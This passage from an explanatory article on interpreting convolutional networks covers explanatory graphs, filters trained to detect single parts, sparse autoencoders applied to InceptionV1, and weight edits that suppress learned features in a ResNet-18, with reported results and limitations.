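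1. For each node, it keeps an expected position and a list of related nodes in the layer above.
2. On each training image, it uses the positions found for those related nodes to predict where the part should be.
3. It assigns each peak to the nodes whose predictions fit best, and sends peaks that fit none of them to a spare node for noise.
4. It adjusts the expected positions and the lists to fit the images better, and repeats.

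A horse's neck might usually lie 10 pixels to the left of its head and 20 pixels below it. If the head in a new image is at (100, 40), with the second coordinate measured from the top, the graph predicts the neck at (90, 60). A peak at (88, 61) fits that prediction well, while one at (150, 120) is probably background.

In *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) applied the method to VGG-16, residual networks, and part of an image generator. They report that each node marked the same part across images. With only a few labelled images to name the nodes, the graphs located parts better than rival methods, including some trained on labelled parts.

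This is good evidence that a filter's weaker peaks contain usable information, which pictures of its strongest response leave out. But the method can separate patterns only if they have a stable layout, and it is designed to discard textures. It also identifies a node partly from activity in later layers, so the filter does not compute the node by itself, and the graph shows little about how the network uses the part.

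### Training each filter to detect one part

Zhang, Wu and Zhu instead prevented the filters in their interpretable network from responding to several unrelated things. Their method cannot explain a network that already exists, but it does show what a network loses when its filters have to be interpretable.

The method compares each feature map with a set of templates. For a map of *n* by *n* positions there are *n*² positive templates, one for each place where the part might be. With the researchers' settings, the value of a template at a distance *d* from its centre, counted in steps along rows and columns, is:

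*t* = τ · max(1 − 4*d*/*n*, −1)

On a map of 8 by 8 positions, a template has the value τ at its centre, τ/2 one step away, 0 at two steps, −τ/2 at three and −τ from four steps onwards. A feature map fits a template well if it has one compact peak where the template peaks and no activity elsewhere. One more template has the value −τ everywhere and fits a map with no activity.

The templates affect the network in two ways. A mask multiplies the feature map by the template centred on its strongest activation and replaces negative results with zero, so activity two or more steps away in the example never reaches the next layer. In addition, training minimises a loss for each filter:

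loss = −*MI*(*X*; *T*)

*MI* is the mutual information between the feature maps *X* and the templates *T*, which measures how much knowing a map reduces uncertainty about which template it matches. Minimising the loss pushes a filter to respond in a single place on images of one category and not to respond to other categories. The network assigns the filter to the category that activates it most, and nobody has to label any parts.

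To test the filters, the researchers trained networks to tell one kind of animal from other images. They measured how often a filter's active region overlapped with its best-matching part by more than 0.2 on the intersection-over-union scale. The results for six animals were:

| Network | Ordinary filters | Interpretable filters | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
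| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 98.7% | 95.4% |

Across all the tests on single animals, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. The largest drop more than tripled VGG-16's error rate, from 1.3% to 4.6%. When the networks had to distinguish between several animals, the interpretable versions were more accurate, by 0.5 to 8 points. The researchers suggest that clear filters early in training make the rest of the learning easier. However, the tasks with several animals had only 6 or 30 categories, and with 1,000, each category would get very few filters of its own.

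The overlap scores come from the feature maps after masking, so part of the gain comes from deleting everything away from the main peak. The gain is still a real property of the network, since later layers receive only the masked maps, but it doesn't show how much the loss contributes. The longer 2019 version compared networks with and without the loss. In the top layer, the distance between a filter's strongest response and known landmarks on the animal was about as stable with the mask alone as with the mask and the loss together. For VGG-16, the variation was 0.094 of the image's diagonal without the loss and 0.096 with it.

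The loss made more difference before the mask was applied. In VGG-16, it raised the share of a filter's activity inside the area the mask keeps from 37% to 57%. The mask still had to remove the remaining 43%.

The longer version also reports that smaller changes to an image were enough to fool the interpretable networks, which the researchers attribute to these networks ignoring textures. It adds that the method assumes one object per image and does not suit early layers, where filters mostly respond to textures. The researchers left residual networks out of both studies. These networks add the output of earlier layers to that of later ones, so a single feature map contains patterns from several filters. This is a large gap because many later classifiers have this design.

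### Learning new directions with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder leaves the original network as it is and looks for directions that describe its activations more simply. It is a small extra network that usually has more features than the layer has units. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) sets out the standard form. Given a layer's activations *a*, the autoencoder computes a strength *z* for each feature, then rebuilds the activations from the features' directions *d*:

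*z*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *a* + *b*ᵢ)

*a*′ = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Training adjusts the weights *e*, the biases *b* and the directions *d* to minimise:

loss = ‖*a* − *a*′‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + …)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second penalises using many features or using them strongly. In the example with three features, a cat gives the activations (0.87, 0.5). Describing them with one direction for each unit gives a penalty of (0.87 + 0.5)λ = 1.37λ. A single "cat" direction describes them equally well and reduces the penalty to λ, so the second term favours it.

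In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton applied this method to five early layers of the network. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as there were units to describe. She looked at photographs from ten bands of activation, from zero to the maximum, to avoid judging features only by their extremes.

The autoencoder split several units into clearer features. Olah's team had been unable to classify unit 44 in an early layer, and the autoencoder separated it into features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and fine stripes. Unit 376 in mixed3b, which responds most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side, became a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Other features responded to curves at angles that the original curve detectors miss.

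Unit 359 in mixed3b responds to curves at two very different angles. Gorton's autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with a heavier penalty (a larger λ). As the penalty rose, the double feature weakened and the single ones grew stronger. This fits the idea that the unit combines two separate features. It also shows that the features found depend partly on the researcher's choice of λ, and not only on what the network contains.

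Gorton presents these as examples and does not claim to have tested the trend systematically. She used visualisation, exemplars and drawn curves, which show what the features respond to but not how they affect the output. For two of the layers, she trained each autoencoder on only one of the module's parallel branches. Later experiments on all of mixed3b showed that this misses features. Some features had about 80% of their weight on the branch with 5-by-5 filters and others had almost none there, while many seemed to be spread across branches.

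*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* reports features spread across layers as well, and calls for automatic labelling to give an overview of the whole network. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, had helped to develop sparse autoencoders for language models. In December 2026, the company's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months, as Jack Lindsey wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update".

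### Do visualisation and ablation work better on directions?

The evidence that sparse autoencoders improve visualisation is mixed. In the comparisons described earlier, sparse-autoencoder directions were no more predictable than units when measured with Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's program. Synthetic images made from such directions kept the original class more often than those made from units in a vision transformer, but less often than those made from units in ResNet-50. Gorton's examples show that an autoencoder can clear up particular mixed units, but these comparisons do not show a general advantage in convolutional networks.

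If the autoencoder has found the right features, ablating one of them should affect fewer unrelated things than ablating a unit. In the example with three features, removing unit 2 weakened the readings for cats and cars and eliminated the one for grass. Setting the "cat" feature to zero removes the reading for cats but doesn't affect an image of a car, because the feature was already zero there.

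In *SALVE*, Vegard Flovik tested the effect of such features on a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer before the class scores and found that one feature dominated each class. He then edited the network's final weights permanently. If *c* is a unit's share in the chosen feature, each weight *w* from that unit becomes:

*w*′ = *w* · max(0, 1 − α|*c*|)

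With α = 1 and a share of 0.5, the weight is halved. Suppressing the main "church" feature in this way reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes. On a photograph containing both a church and a golf ball, the network's prediction changed from "church" to "golf ball".

A feature for towers was active on churches and on old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but barely changed it on churches, which the network could probably still recognise by other features such as stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, so the tower feature seems to have counted against that class. Exemplars alone would have shown the feature's link with both churches and petrol pumps, but not that, of the two, only petrol pumps depended on it.

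These experiments show that learned features can have specific effects on the output, but not that features are better targets than filters. Flovik's two comparison methods suppressed a class about equally well, and neither removes single filters. One used the same features, and the other used a different kind of weight edit. His edit turns down units, so it can also weaken any other feature that uses the same units. Side effects were small with ten classes and larger on CIFAR-100, where the 100 classes shared more of their features. A direct comparison would remove a mixed unit and the features found inside it from the same network, one at a time, and measure the errors on every class.
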